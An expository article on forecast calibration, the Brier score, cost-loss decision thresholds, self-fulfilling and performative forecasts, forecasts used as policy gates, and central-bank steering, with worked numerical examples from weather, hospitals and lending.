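# Calibration of forecasts used as policy targets and deployment gates

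## What does calibration promise someone who acts on a forecast?

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a forecaster assigns to an event before anyone knows whether it will happen. Weather services publish a chance of rain, and doctors estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack. Often the number only informs a decision that someone has to make anyway, but some rules tie an action to the forecast. For example, a guideline recommends a drug once the estimated risk passes a stated level, or an AI developer commits to extra safeguards once it expects its next system to reach some level of ability.

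The usual test of a probability forecast is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days for which she announced a 30% chance, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, treats this as a matter of counting. The sum of calibrated probabilities over a set of cases equals the number of events that occur. If 100 events each have a calibrated forecast of 0.6, about 60 will happen, but no one can tell from the forecasts which 60.

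### Ten days of rain

Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, each give a chance of rain for the same ten days, and it rains on four of them.

| Day | Outcome | Ann's forecast | Ann's squared error | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 2 | dry | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | dry | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 4 | rain | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
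| 5 | dry | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 6 | rain | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 7 | dry | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 8 | dry | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 9 | rain | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 10 | dry | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.24 | | 0.20 |

Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated. Ann announced 0.4 every day, and it rained on 40% of the days. Ben announced 0.6 on five days, three of them wet, and 0.2 on the other five, one of them wet. But Ann only repeated the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, so nobody could use her forecasts to tell one day from another. Ben's forecasts have resolution, meaning they separate cases that turn out differently. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) points out that a constant forecast has no resolution, however well calibrated it is.

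The average squared error in the last row is the Brier score. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to announce anything other than what they believed. The squared error has that property. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q and announces p, she expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on what she announces, and it is smallest when p equals q. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gave an example of ten rain forecasts with rain on three days. They scored 0.19, against 0.42 for a forecaster who announced 0.3 every time. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his figures are twice what the table's method would give.)

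The same algebra splits the score into parts. Group the forecasts by announced value, and for each group compare the value with the frequency of the event. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the steps, which lead to a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration. It is the average squared gap between the announced values and the group frequencies. Resolution is the average squared gap between the group frequencies and the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and the forecaster can't affect it. Ann's score is 0 − 0 + 0.24 and Ben's is 0 − 0.04 + 0.24. A forecast beats the base rate only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses this as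 its standard of usefulness.

Ten days are far too few to establish that anyone is calibrated. Höltgen gives a bound on how badly a sample can mislead. If a method's forecasts are off by 0.2 on average over a large population of cases, the chance that the error looks smaller than 0.05 is at most about one in ten for a random sample of 200 cases, and at most about four in a thousand for a sample of 500. Governments rarely act on forecasts that are made in such large numbers.

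### When to act

Meteorologists have a simple model of what a forecast is worth to its user, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to the early twentieth century. The user can either pay a cost C for protection or risk a loss L if the event happens. On days when a calibrated forecaster announces a probability p, the event happens a fraction p of the time, so going without protection costs pL on average. Protection is therefore cheaper when C is less than pL, that is, when p exceeds C/L. If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, the user should take it whenever the probability is above 0.1.

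The same reasoning gives different thresholds for different losses. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella has a loss of 1 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, while being caught in the rain without it has a loss of 3. If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so carrying it is better when p is above 0.25.

Suppose a market trader can pay 30 to put up an awning, and loses 100 in spoiled goods if it rains on an uncovered stall. The threshold is then 0.3. Over the ten days, a trader who never puts up the awning loses 400, and one who always does pays 300. Ann's forecast is always above 0.3, so a trader who follows her also pays 300, and could have done as well knowing only the local climate. A trader who follows Ben pays 150 to put up the awning on five days and loses 100 on the one rainy day without it, for a total of 250. With perfect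 forecasts the total would have been 120. Compared with always putting up the awning, Ben's forecasts therefore save 50 out of a possible 180, or 28%. Richardson calls this fraction the value of the forecasts.

Calibration made the bill predictable. Before the ten days began, Ben's trader could have predicted a cost of 150 for awnings plus 0.2 × 100 on each of the five uncovered days, and that is what the trader paid. Ann's trader could predict the bill of 300 just as exactly. Höltgen proves that if forecasts are calibrated on the sets of cases where the stakes are equal, expected costs equal actual costs, and the policy with the best expected result also has the best actual one. So calibration guarantees that the user can take the forecast probability at face value and that C/L is the right threshold for acting, but how much the user saves depends on the forecast's resolution.

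Perdomo and Recht argue that calibration "doesn't mean much" beyond giving people a shared way to interpret the numbers. Höltgen replies that when two forecasters separate cases equally well, the calibrated one leads to better decisions. The shared interpretation is also useful in practice. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) notes that it allows one team to produce the forecasts and another to choose the action. It also allows a firm to replace an old bankruptcy model with a better one without working out a new cutoff.

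The threshold for acting, though, differs between users. Richardson collects estimates of the cost-loss ratio (C/L) from earlier studies, such as 0.03 for raisin growers deciding whether to protect a drying crop and 0.125 for winter road-gritting. In his analysis of five-day rain forecasts from the European weather centre, yes-or-no forecasts gave users with ratios near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect foresight, but gave users below 0.2 or above 0.6 nothing. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose the probability at which to act.

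### Where miscalibration hurts

Keep the same ten days and the same trader, and let Ben announce other numbers.

| Announced on the five days with one wet day | Announced on the five days with three wet days | Bill the trader expects | Bill the trader pays | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (calibrated) | 0.6 (calibrated) | 250 | 250 | 0.200 |
| 0.35 | 0.6 | 300 | 300 | 0.211 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 250 | 250 | 0.245 |
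| 0 | 0.6 | 150 | 250 | 0.220 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 250 | 450 | 0.360 |

Announcing 0.35 where 0.2 was right is an error of 0.15, but it moves the forecast above the trader's threshold of 0.3. The trader then puts up the awning every day, and Ben's forecasts are no longer useful to them. Announcing 0.9 where 0.6 was right is an error twice as large, but it does the trader no harm, because 0.6 was already above the threshold. The Brier score penalizes the second error more, and with that error Ben scores even worse than Ann does with her constant 0.4.

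Someone who acts on a forecast benefits from threshold calibration, which means that each announced probability lies on the same side of the user's threshold for acting as the event's actual frequency when that probability is announced. A wrong probability adds expense only when it calls for a different action than the right one would. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) makes this point about the choice between releasing a machine's answer and paying for a review. Whether a forecast has this property depends on the user's threshold. A trader whose awning cost 75 would have been right to ignore a forecast of 0.6 and wrong to act on 0.9.

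In the table row with 0 in place of 0.2, the trader makes the right choices but expects a bill of 150 and pays 250, which matters to anyone who has to budget. *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, by Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, introduced the term "threshold calibration" for a more demanding condition that rules this out, because it requires the forecaster to predict the cost of every cutoff rule correctly. In the last row, where Ben has his two numbers the wrong way round, the forecasts still add up to four wet days, so they are right on average, but following them costs more than ignoring the weather altogether.

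In 2013 two American heart associations recommended statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease exceeded 7.5%. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, point out that this threshold implies a judgement that the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise fall ill is about twelve times the harm of treating someone who would not. They cite evidence that the accompanying calculator substantially overestimates risk. This does not change the treatment decision for a patient whose true risk is 30%, but it can mean years of unnecessary treatment for one whose true risk is 5%. They also prove that a score that rises with actual risk does as well as any rescaling of it could if and only if it is calibrated at the threshold.

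*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that using a model to choose whom to treat is better than treating nobody exactly when the event rate among the people it flags is above the treatment threshold, and better than treating everybody exactly when the rate among the rest is below it. Forecasts that are too high tend to do worse than treating nobody at thresholds above the base rate, while forecasts that are too low tend to do worse than treating everybody at thresholds below it.

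A forecast that is very close to a calibrated one can still mislead someone who acts at a threshold. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) consider an event that happens in 75% of cases and a user who acts at a threshold of 0.75. If the forecaster announces slightly less than 0.75 whenever the event is coming and slightly more whenever it is not, every forecast is almost identical to the calibrated constant 0.75, but every decision is wrong. They propose measuring miscalibration over ranges of forecasts. For each interval, they take the difference between the sum of the forecasts in it and the number of events in those cases, then divide by the total number of cases. The measure is the largest such value over all intervals. No order-preserving relabelling of the forecasts could reduce the user's expected loss by more than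 twice this value.

General scores can hide this because they average over users. Richardson notes that the Brier skill score, the proportion by which a forecast improves on the base rate's Brier score, equals the forecast's average value to users spread evenly across every C/L from 0 to 1. For heavy rain, which fell in 2% of cases, the European forecasts had a skill score of 0.06, but the users they suited best could have had about 0.6 of the value of a perfect forecast. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared a conventional weather model with a machine-learning one on frost protection, heat protection and wind-power sales, and found that the better model could change from one task to the next. They found no published cost figures and had to invent their own, so their result shows that rankings can change for plausible users. It is unknown how often they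 change for real farmers.

### Forecast, projection, target, measurement

Every number so far has been a forecast, a statement of what the forecaster expects to happen. Policy documents are also full of measurements, projections and targets, which can look the same. For example, a figure of 1,000 hospital admissions a day during an epidemic is a measurement if hospitals counted that many yesterday. It is a forecast if modellers expect that many a day next month, all things considered. It is a projection if they calculate that there would be that many provided nobody changed their behaviour, which they may think quite unlikely. It is a target if the health ministry means to adjust its restrictions until the expected figure is 1,000.

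Epidemiologists have had to insist on these distinctions. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* reports a workshop where a British modeller complained that people call projections, scenarios and worst cases "forecasts". *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, which assesses a programme that pooled such work, separates models of "what will happen" from models of "what would happen if", but acknowledges that the boundary is not sharp. Measurements can also be hard to separate from forecasts. When testing is limited, the number of new infections today is an estimate with a probability distribution, which modellers call a nowcast.

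Calibration applies directly only to forecasts and nowcasts. A projection can be calibrated only among the cases where its assumptions came true, and there may be no such cases. Calibration does not apply to targets, since a missed target can reflect weak policy as easily as bad foresight.

### Advice, target, gate

A forecast can be used in a decision in several ways, each with different requirements. When it is advice, readers weigh it alongside other considerations, and each can choose their own threshold for acting, as the raisin grower and the road-gritter do. The forecast then needs to be calibrated across its whole range, because the forecaster does not know the readers' thresholds.

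Policy-makers who use a forecast as a target adjust policy until the forecast reaches a chosen value. For example, a central bank might move its interest rate until forecast inflation two years ahead is 2%. The forecast then depends on the policy, so the bank needs to know what inflation would be under each interest rate it might set, which is closer to a set of projections than to a single forecast.

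A gate is a rule that allows, requires or forbids an action when a forecast crosses a stated value. The statin guideline comes close to one, though a doctor may still depart from it. Calibration matters most near the stated value, and whoever writes the rule fixes C/L for everyone it covers. Richardson warns that nobody can choose a suitable threshold without knowing the user's costs and losses. That warning applies fully to gates, because the people who bear those costs can no longer choose their own threshold.

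A forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, and the trader's arithmetic depends on that. When a forecast governs policy, it may change the outcome. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that such performative forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Officials may prevent each danger the forecasts reveal, so that the record shows hardly any link between good forecasts and events. The forecaster may have a stake in whether the number falls above or below a limit. And if a gate blocks an action, the forecast of that action's consequences may never be tested.

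## Can a forecast that changes its own outcome be accurate?

Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later helped found game theory, argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are in general impossible, because people who believe a forecast react to it, and their reactions make it wrong. He used an example from Sherlock Holmes, in which Holmes is fleeing Professor Moriarty by train and can ride to Dover or get off at a stop on the way. If Moriarty expects him at Dover, Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can work that out too, in which case Holmes should stay on, and so on without end. If a newspaper printed "Holmes will go to Dover", Moriarty would go to Dover and Holmes would get off early.

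Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his example, depositors wrongly believe that a sound bank is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their savings, and by the next day the bank has failed. The false belief becomes true because depositors act on it, and Merton warned that the prophet will then cite the failure as proof of having been right all along. He contrasted this with forecasts of the return of Halley's comet, which do not change its orbit.

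*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives medical examples of both self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts. Some hospitals use a model to flag patients who are likely to be readmitted soon after discharge. Staff follow up the flagged patients, and some stay well as a result, so the forecasts look too high and the model seems less accurate than it is. Other models estimate the chance that a patient will die. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as forecast, which makes the model seem more accurate than it is.

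### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1954 the political scientist Herbert Simon and, separately, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern. They showed that a forecaster who knows how people will react can build the reaction into the forecast. Simon applied this to polls that sway elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani applied it to price forecasts that producers use to decide how much to supply.

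Suppose a radio station announces the probability p of a traffic jam on a bridge tomorrow. The higher the number, the more drivers take another route, so the actual probability is 0.9 − 0.5p. If the station announces 0.9, the probability falls to 0.45, and the forecast is wrong. If it announces 0.45, more drivers use the bridge and the probability is 0.675, so that forecast is wrong too. But if it announces 0.6, the probability is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the forecast is accurate.

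The bridge example generalizes. Let r(p), the response function, be the probability of the event when the forecaster announces p. Since r(p) is a probability, r(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. If r is continuous (has no jumps), the difference must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. If the forecaster announces that p, the event has probability p and the forecast is accurate. Such a p is a fixed point of r. Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which gives the same result for several quantities at once.

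This refutes Morgenstern's general claim, but it proves only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, the forecaster has to know the response function, including how many people will believe the forecast. If only half of the drivers listen to the radio, the response might be 0.9 − 0.25p, and the correct announcement is 0.72 instead of 0.6. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, thinks this is so demanding that public forecasters may never learn the correct number. He cites Rothschild's 1964 extension of the 1954 model, in which the market price never reaches equilibrium if the public forecast is even slightly off. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

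Palacio-Vera's own model gives more grounds for optimism in some situations. It includes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Both revise their expectations after each error. When there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe her. When nearly everyone is a tracker, accuracy depends on whether people believe the forecaster, since a fully believed forecast brings about its own outcome.

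When an outcome becomes more likely as its forecast rises, there may be several correct forecasts, a difficulty the fixed-point argument leaves open. Suppose that when a respected analyst announces a probability p that a bank will fail, the actual probability becomes 3p² − 2p³. Announcements of 0, 0.5 and 1 are then all correct. Announcing 1 causes the bank to fail and announcing 0 ensures that it survives, but the two forecasts are equally accurate.

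### When the response jumps

The 1954 argument requires the outcome's probability to change continuously with the forecast, and a gate can make it jump. Suppose an infection-control team announces each week the probability of an outbreak on a hospital ward. If the announced probability is below 0.5, the hospital does nothing, and an outbreak follows with probability 0.8. If it is 0.5 or more, the hospital restricts visits and isolates patients, which cuts the probability of an outbreak to 0.1.

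| Announced probability | Safeguards | Actual probability | Error of the forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no | 0.8 | 0.7 too low | 0.650 |
| 0.49 | no | 0.8 | 0.31 too low | 0.256 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0.1 | 0.4 too high | 0.250 |
| 0.51 | yes | 0.1 | 0.41 too high | 0.258 |
| 0.8 | yes | 0.1 | 0.7 too high | 0.580 |

No fixed number is correct, because every announcement below 0.5 leads to a probability of 0.8 and every other announcement leads to 0.1. This holds even if the team knows exactly how the hospital will respond, although that kind of knowledge was all the radio station needed. The announcement with the lowest expected squared error is 0.5, which is 0.4 too high.

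The team can still make its average forecast match the outbreak rate by choosing its number at random each week. Suppose it announces 0.49 with probability w and 0.51 otherwise. The average announcement is then 0.51 − 0.02w, and outbreaks occur in a fraction 0.1 + 0.7w of weeks. The two are equal when w is 0.41/0.72, or about 0.57. Over 1,000 weeks, the team then announces 0.49 about 569 times, followed by about 456 outbreaks, and 0.51 about 431 times, followed by about 43 outbreaks. The total is about 499 outbreaks, which is also the sum of the 1,000 forecasts.

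The forecasts are right on average, but both numbers are badly misleading. An outbreak is very likely when the team announces 0.49 and unlikely when it announces 0.51. A routine calibration check could easily miss this because analysts often group similar forecasts. If they put everything from 0.45 to 0.55 in one group, they will find that both the average forecast and the outbreak rate are 0.499. They will see the problem only if they split the group at the gate.

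Matching the average forecast to the outbreak rate is a weak test of accuracy. A team that announced a probability of 0 in 53% of weeks and 1 in the rest would also have an average forecast equal to its outbreak rate of 0.47, but nobody would call its forecasts accurate.

### Retraining until the forecasts settle

Organisations that use statistical models face the same problem in practice. A bank trains a model on past loans and charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which raises that risk for some of them. When outcomes drift away from the forecasts, the bank retrains the model on newer loans. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of this loop in *Performative Prediction*.

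Research on performative prediction uses a distribution map, which assigns to a model's settings θ the distribution D(θ) of cases and outcomes observed once the model is in use. The map covers more than a response function does, because the model may affect who turns up and what they report as well as the outcome. Loan applicants, for example, may rearrange their finances to suit the bank's model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the idea includes many other machine learning problems as special cases.

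The quantity to judge a model by is then its performative risk, which is its average loss (the squared error, for example) on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The settings θ appear twice in this formula, so changing the model changes both the forecasts and the cases used to test them. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, and performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own use produced. If the bank retrained a stable model on that data, it would get the same model back.

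A forecast that is calibrated to the outcomes it produces can have a higher error than one that is not. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the following numbers fit their formulas. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case, one prone to an event and the other not. The event happens with probability 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5) in the prone cases, where p is the forecast, and with probability 0.3 + 0.2(p − 0.5) in the others, so the forecasts are mildly self-fulfilling. The stable forecasts, 0.75 and 0.25, are exactly calibrated and have an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecaster who announces 0.83 and 0.17 has a lower error, 0.183, even though the event happens in only 77% of the cases given the higher forecast. Her exaggeration makes the outcomes more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the miscalibration adds.

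Retraining moves the forecast towards a stable value. In the same example, a forecaster who starts with 0.7 for the prone cases sees the event happen 74% of the time and, after retraining, forecasts 0.74. The event then happens 74.8% of the time, and 74.96% after the next retraining, as the forecasts approach 0.75.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model whenever ε < γ/β. Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, or how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model's settings. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β is a limit on how fast its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero if this factor is below 1. For a single probability scored by squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the steepest slope of the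 response function. The condition then means that raising the forecast by 0.1 must change the event's probability by less than 0.1.

In the bridge example, the slope is one half. A station that always announced the last jam rate it observed would go from 0.9 to 0.45, 0.675 and 0.5625, and eventually settle on 0.6. If drivers reacted more strongly, making the probability 1.1 − 1.2p, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct, but the station would not find it by this method. Starting from 0.55, it would announce 0.44, then 0.572, then 0.414, moving further from 0.5 each time. The condition can't be relaxed in general, because Perdomo and colleagues construct cases where retraining fails when any one of their assumptions is violated.

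A gate has no finite slope at the threshold, so the condition always fails there. If the infection team kept retraining on its latest results, its forecast would alternate between 0.8 and 0.1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the event is certain if the forecast is below one half and impossible otherwise.

When people respond to a forecast, a single stable model may not exist, and if the response is strong, it may be practically impossible to compute even when it does. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show that a forecaster doesn't need to find one. She can use any learning method with "no regret", which means that in the long run its average loss is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. She runs the method for many rounds, keeps all the models it produces, and picks one at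 random whenever she needs a forecast. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is stable however people respond to it, even if their response jumps.

In the hospital example, the method could simply be to announce the share of all past weeks that had an outbreak. While that share is below 0.5, the hospital does nothing, and frequent outbreaks raise it. Once the share reaches 0.5, the hospital introduces safeguards, which lower it again. The announcements cluster around 0.5, with about 57% of them below it. The team would therefore behave much like the random forecaster without intending to.

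Gates of this kind are common. Farina and Perdomo mention schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to pupils whose forecast chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and they report a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff. Stability in such a setting means only that the forecaster has no reason to change her model given the data she sees, all of which her own models produced.

### Which tests can such a forecast pass?

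Perdomo's 2025 paper gives the most general answer so far to how much a team can get right beyond being right on average. It covers cases where a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, but not the characteristics of the person or thing the forecast is about.

In this theory, a test is a rule for weighting errors. The error in each case is y − p, where y is the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not) and p is the forecast. The test multiplies each error by a weight c(x, p), which may depend on the characteristics x of the case and on the forecast, and averages the results over all cases. The forecasts pass if the average is close to zero. With a weight of 1 for every case, the test checks only whether forecasts are right on average, which is what the 1954 papers considered. With a weight of 1 for patients over 60 and 0 for everyone else, it checks whether forecasts are right on average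 for older patients. Forecasts that pass every test in a collection are "multicalibrated" for that collection.

Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always meet this standard for a chosen collection of tests, whatever the response function and without knowing it. His method adapts an algorithm for forecasting against an opponent to the performative case. Before each forecast, for every number it might announce, the algorithm adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to cases that resemble the present one and to forecasts close to that number. A positive sum means that such forecasts have been too low. The algorithm announces a number at which the sum is zero, or 1 if the sum is still positive at 1, or 0 if it is negative at 0. Whatever happens next, the new error can't add to the accumulated ones. This holds even if an opponent chooses the outcome after seeing the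 forecast, so it also holds however people react to the forecast. At the end, the forecaster keeps all the rules used along the way and picks one at random for each new case.

The guarantee needs a lot of cases. For ten tests at 95% confidence, Perdomo's bound limits the average error to 0.12 after 10,000 forecasts. After 200 forecasts the limit is 0.87, which is so close to the worst possible error that it is of little use. People must also respond to the forecasts in the same way throughout, and they may learn to react differently over that many rounds.

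To find a zero, the algorithm needs weights that change continuously with the forecast. Otherwise the sum can jump from positive to negative without ever being zero, just as the response can jump past the correct forecast at a gate. Perdomo's algorithm therefore handles only collections of tests that give nearly equal values to nearly equal forecasts.

In the hospital, this restriction makes all the difference. For the team that mixes 0.49 and 0.51, the result of a test with weight c(p) is

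0.177 × (c(0.49) − c(0.51))

If c is continuous, its values at 0.49 and 0.51 are close together and the result is small. With c(p) = p, for example, it is −0.004. The team can bring the result of any continuous test as near to zero as it likes by choosing numbers still closer to 0.5. But a test with weight 1 at or above the gate and 0 below it, which measures whether forecasts that trigger the safeguards are right on average, gives −0.177. Its result stays near that value however close together the two numbers are.

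A cleverer method would not help the team here. Whenever the team announces a forecast below 0.5, it is more than 0.3 too low, and whenever the team announces 0.5 or more, the forecast is at least 0.4 too high. However the team divides its weeks between the two sides, the test on at least one side will show an error of at least 0.17. This is the important test for someone running a gate, and no forecaster can pass it in this case.

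Researchers have a good reason to prefer continuous tests, though. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, is the average gap between each forecast probability and how often the event happens when that forecast is given. It would detect the hospital's problem, with a value of 0.35. But *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) criticises this measure because it is discontinuous, so tiny changes in the forecasts can alter it sharply. The paper proposes measuring the harm that miscalibration does to people who act on the forecasts. The interval measure of Rossellini and colleagues is also designed to do this, and it would detect the hospital's problem, since the forecasts from 0.5 upwards form an interval with an error of 0.177. A method for assessing forecasts behind a gate therefore needs to distinguish the two sides of the threshold.

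Forecasts that pass the tests may also be nearly uninformative. Perdomo's second main result uses a much weaker response than the hospital's. If the forecast p is at most 0.5, the event happens with probability p + 0.01, and if it is above 0.5, with probability p − 0.01. A forecaster who chooses at random, with equal probability, between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it passes every continuous test, and neither number is off by more than about 0.01. But her forecasts are always about 0.5 and the event happens about half the time, so they explain none of the variance in outcomes, and her average squared error is about 0.25.

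A forecaster who always announced 0 would instead see the event happen 1% of the time, and have an average squared error of 0.01. Announcing 1 would do equally well. The calibrated forecaster announces 0.5, which creates the uncertainty that she then describes accurately. Her forecasts are also stable, because no other forecasts would have done better on the data she sees. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, had already shown that stable models can be far from optimal, and worked out conditions under which it is practical to minimise performative risk directly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable loss functions, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε, so it is small when people respond only weakly to forecasts.

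### Accuracy as the wrong goal

Few people would want the forecaster in that example to choose between 0 and 1 based on which is more predictable. If the event is an outbreak, they would want 0. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) distinguishes forecasting, which aims to match the outcome, from steering, which aims to bring about a good one. In American schools, early-warning systems estimate each pupil's chance of graduating so that staff can help those at risk. If the help works, those pupils graduate and their forecasts look wrong, so Kim and Perdomo call accuracy "a paradoxical notion" in this setting.

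The hospital example shows how far apart the two aims can be. Suppose an outbreak costs 100 and a week of safeguards costs 30. Without safeguards, the average weekly cost is 80. With them it is 40, which is 30 for the safeguards plus an average of 10 for outbreaks.

| What the team announces | Average squared error | Average weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
| always 0.1 | 0.650 | 80 |
| 0.49 or 0.51 at random | 0.257 | 63 |
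| always 0.5 | 0.250 | 40 |
| always 0.9 | 0.730 | 40 |

Always announcing 0.9 is the least accurate policy in the table, yet no other policy costs less. The mixed forecasts are right on average but leave the ward unprotected in more than half of the weeks. If safeguards cost 75 instead of 30, the ranking would change, because protecting the ward would cost 85 a week and doing nothing would cost 80.

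For this decision, the hospital needs two probabilities rather than one, the chance of an outbreak without safeguards and the chance with them. It should buy safeguards when the difference between the two, multiplied by the cost of an outbreak, exceeds the cost of the safeguards. Here the difference is 0.7 and an outbreak costs 100, so safeguards are worth buying at any price below 70. The cost-loss rule for the market trader is the special case in which protection removes the whole loss. Central banks similarly need a forecast for each option when they set interest rates.

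Publishing both numbers also removes the contradiction in a single forecast. The forecast "0.8 without safeguards and 0.1 with them" is correct whether or not the hospital adopts the safeguards. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) develops this solution and compares it to the temperature projections that climate scientists publish for different levels of pollution. However, events can test only the number for the action taken.

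Kim and Perdomo build a general method on the same idea. They assume that each person's outcome depends on that person's characteristics and on the decision made about them, through a fixed but unknown probability function. A forecaster who knew this function could find the best decision for any goal by comparing the expected results of each possible decision. Each goal is a loss function, such as the squared error for someone who wants accuracy, or the number of pupils who fail to graduate for someone who wants to steer the outcome. The true function may be too complicated to learn, but Kim and Perdomo prove that a much simpler model, which they call a performative omnipredictor, is enough. For every goal in a chosen collection, this single model yields decisions at least about as good as those of any rule in a chosen comparison class. The goals may conflict, and the model does not need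 retraining for each one.

This arrangement partly answers the objection to steering that people will stop trusting a forecaster who picks numbers for their effects. Fybish and Susnjak report the philosopher Khosrowi's view that treating a forecast's influence as an opportunity may let the forecaster's values undermine the model's credibility, while trying to cancel the influence may sacrifice real benefits. With an omnipredictor, the forecaster can give honest probabilities for each possible action, and whoever makes the decision has to state the goal openly.

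Kim and Perdomo's method assumes a fixed probability function, which excludes people who change their characteristics to get a better decision, like the loan applicants, and cases where a decision about one person affects others, as it would if an outbreak on one ward spread to the next. To learn the model, they also need data from cases where someone assigned the decisions at random. A school district could perhaps offer extra tutoring by lottery, but a hospital could hardly leave wards unprotected at random when it expects an outbreak in 80% of them. The same problem arises wherever a gate exists to prevent serious harm.

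## What happens when policy steers by the forecast?

Like the hospital, central banks and regulators cannot run the experiment they need, but they do have decades of records. These are hard to interpret because when a policy responds well to a good forecast, the records don't show the forecast's value.

A policy that steers by a forecast can work like a good thermostat. The temperature outside a house swings by thirty degrees over a year, but the heating and cooling make up the difference and keep the rooms at 20°C. Anyone who checked the records would find that the indoor temperature was related to neither the weather nor the energy bill, and might conclude that the owner was wasting money.

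Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, sets out the same problem for a central bank. If inflation stands for its distance from the bank's target, then

inflation = s + u + ε

where s is a shock that the bank can foresee, u is the effect of its policy and ε is a disturbance that nobody can foresee. Inflation is steadiest when the bank sets u = −s, which leaves only ε. Here are five invented years with a target of 2%.

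| Year | Foreseen shock | Policy effect | Unforeseen disturbance | Inflation without the policy | Inflation with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −2 | +0.3 | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −0.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | −0.3 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 | −2 | +2 | +0.3 | 0.3% | 2.3% |

The policy reduces the correlation between the foreseen shock s and inflation from 0.98 to zero, even though the forecast of s was perfect and acting on it cut the average squared distance from the target from 2.07 to 0.07. If the bank had made every correction a fifth too large, the correlation would have been −0.73, and a perfect forecast would have seemed to point in the wrong direction.

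Woodford warns economists against judging an indicator by how well it has predicted inflation. Economists who did so here would find that the indicator s predicts nothing and might advise the bank to stop watching it. Adding the policy u to the analysis doesn't help, because u is always the exact opposite of s, so the data can't separate their effects. To separate them, economists would need years in which the bank departed from its rule for some unrelated reason.

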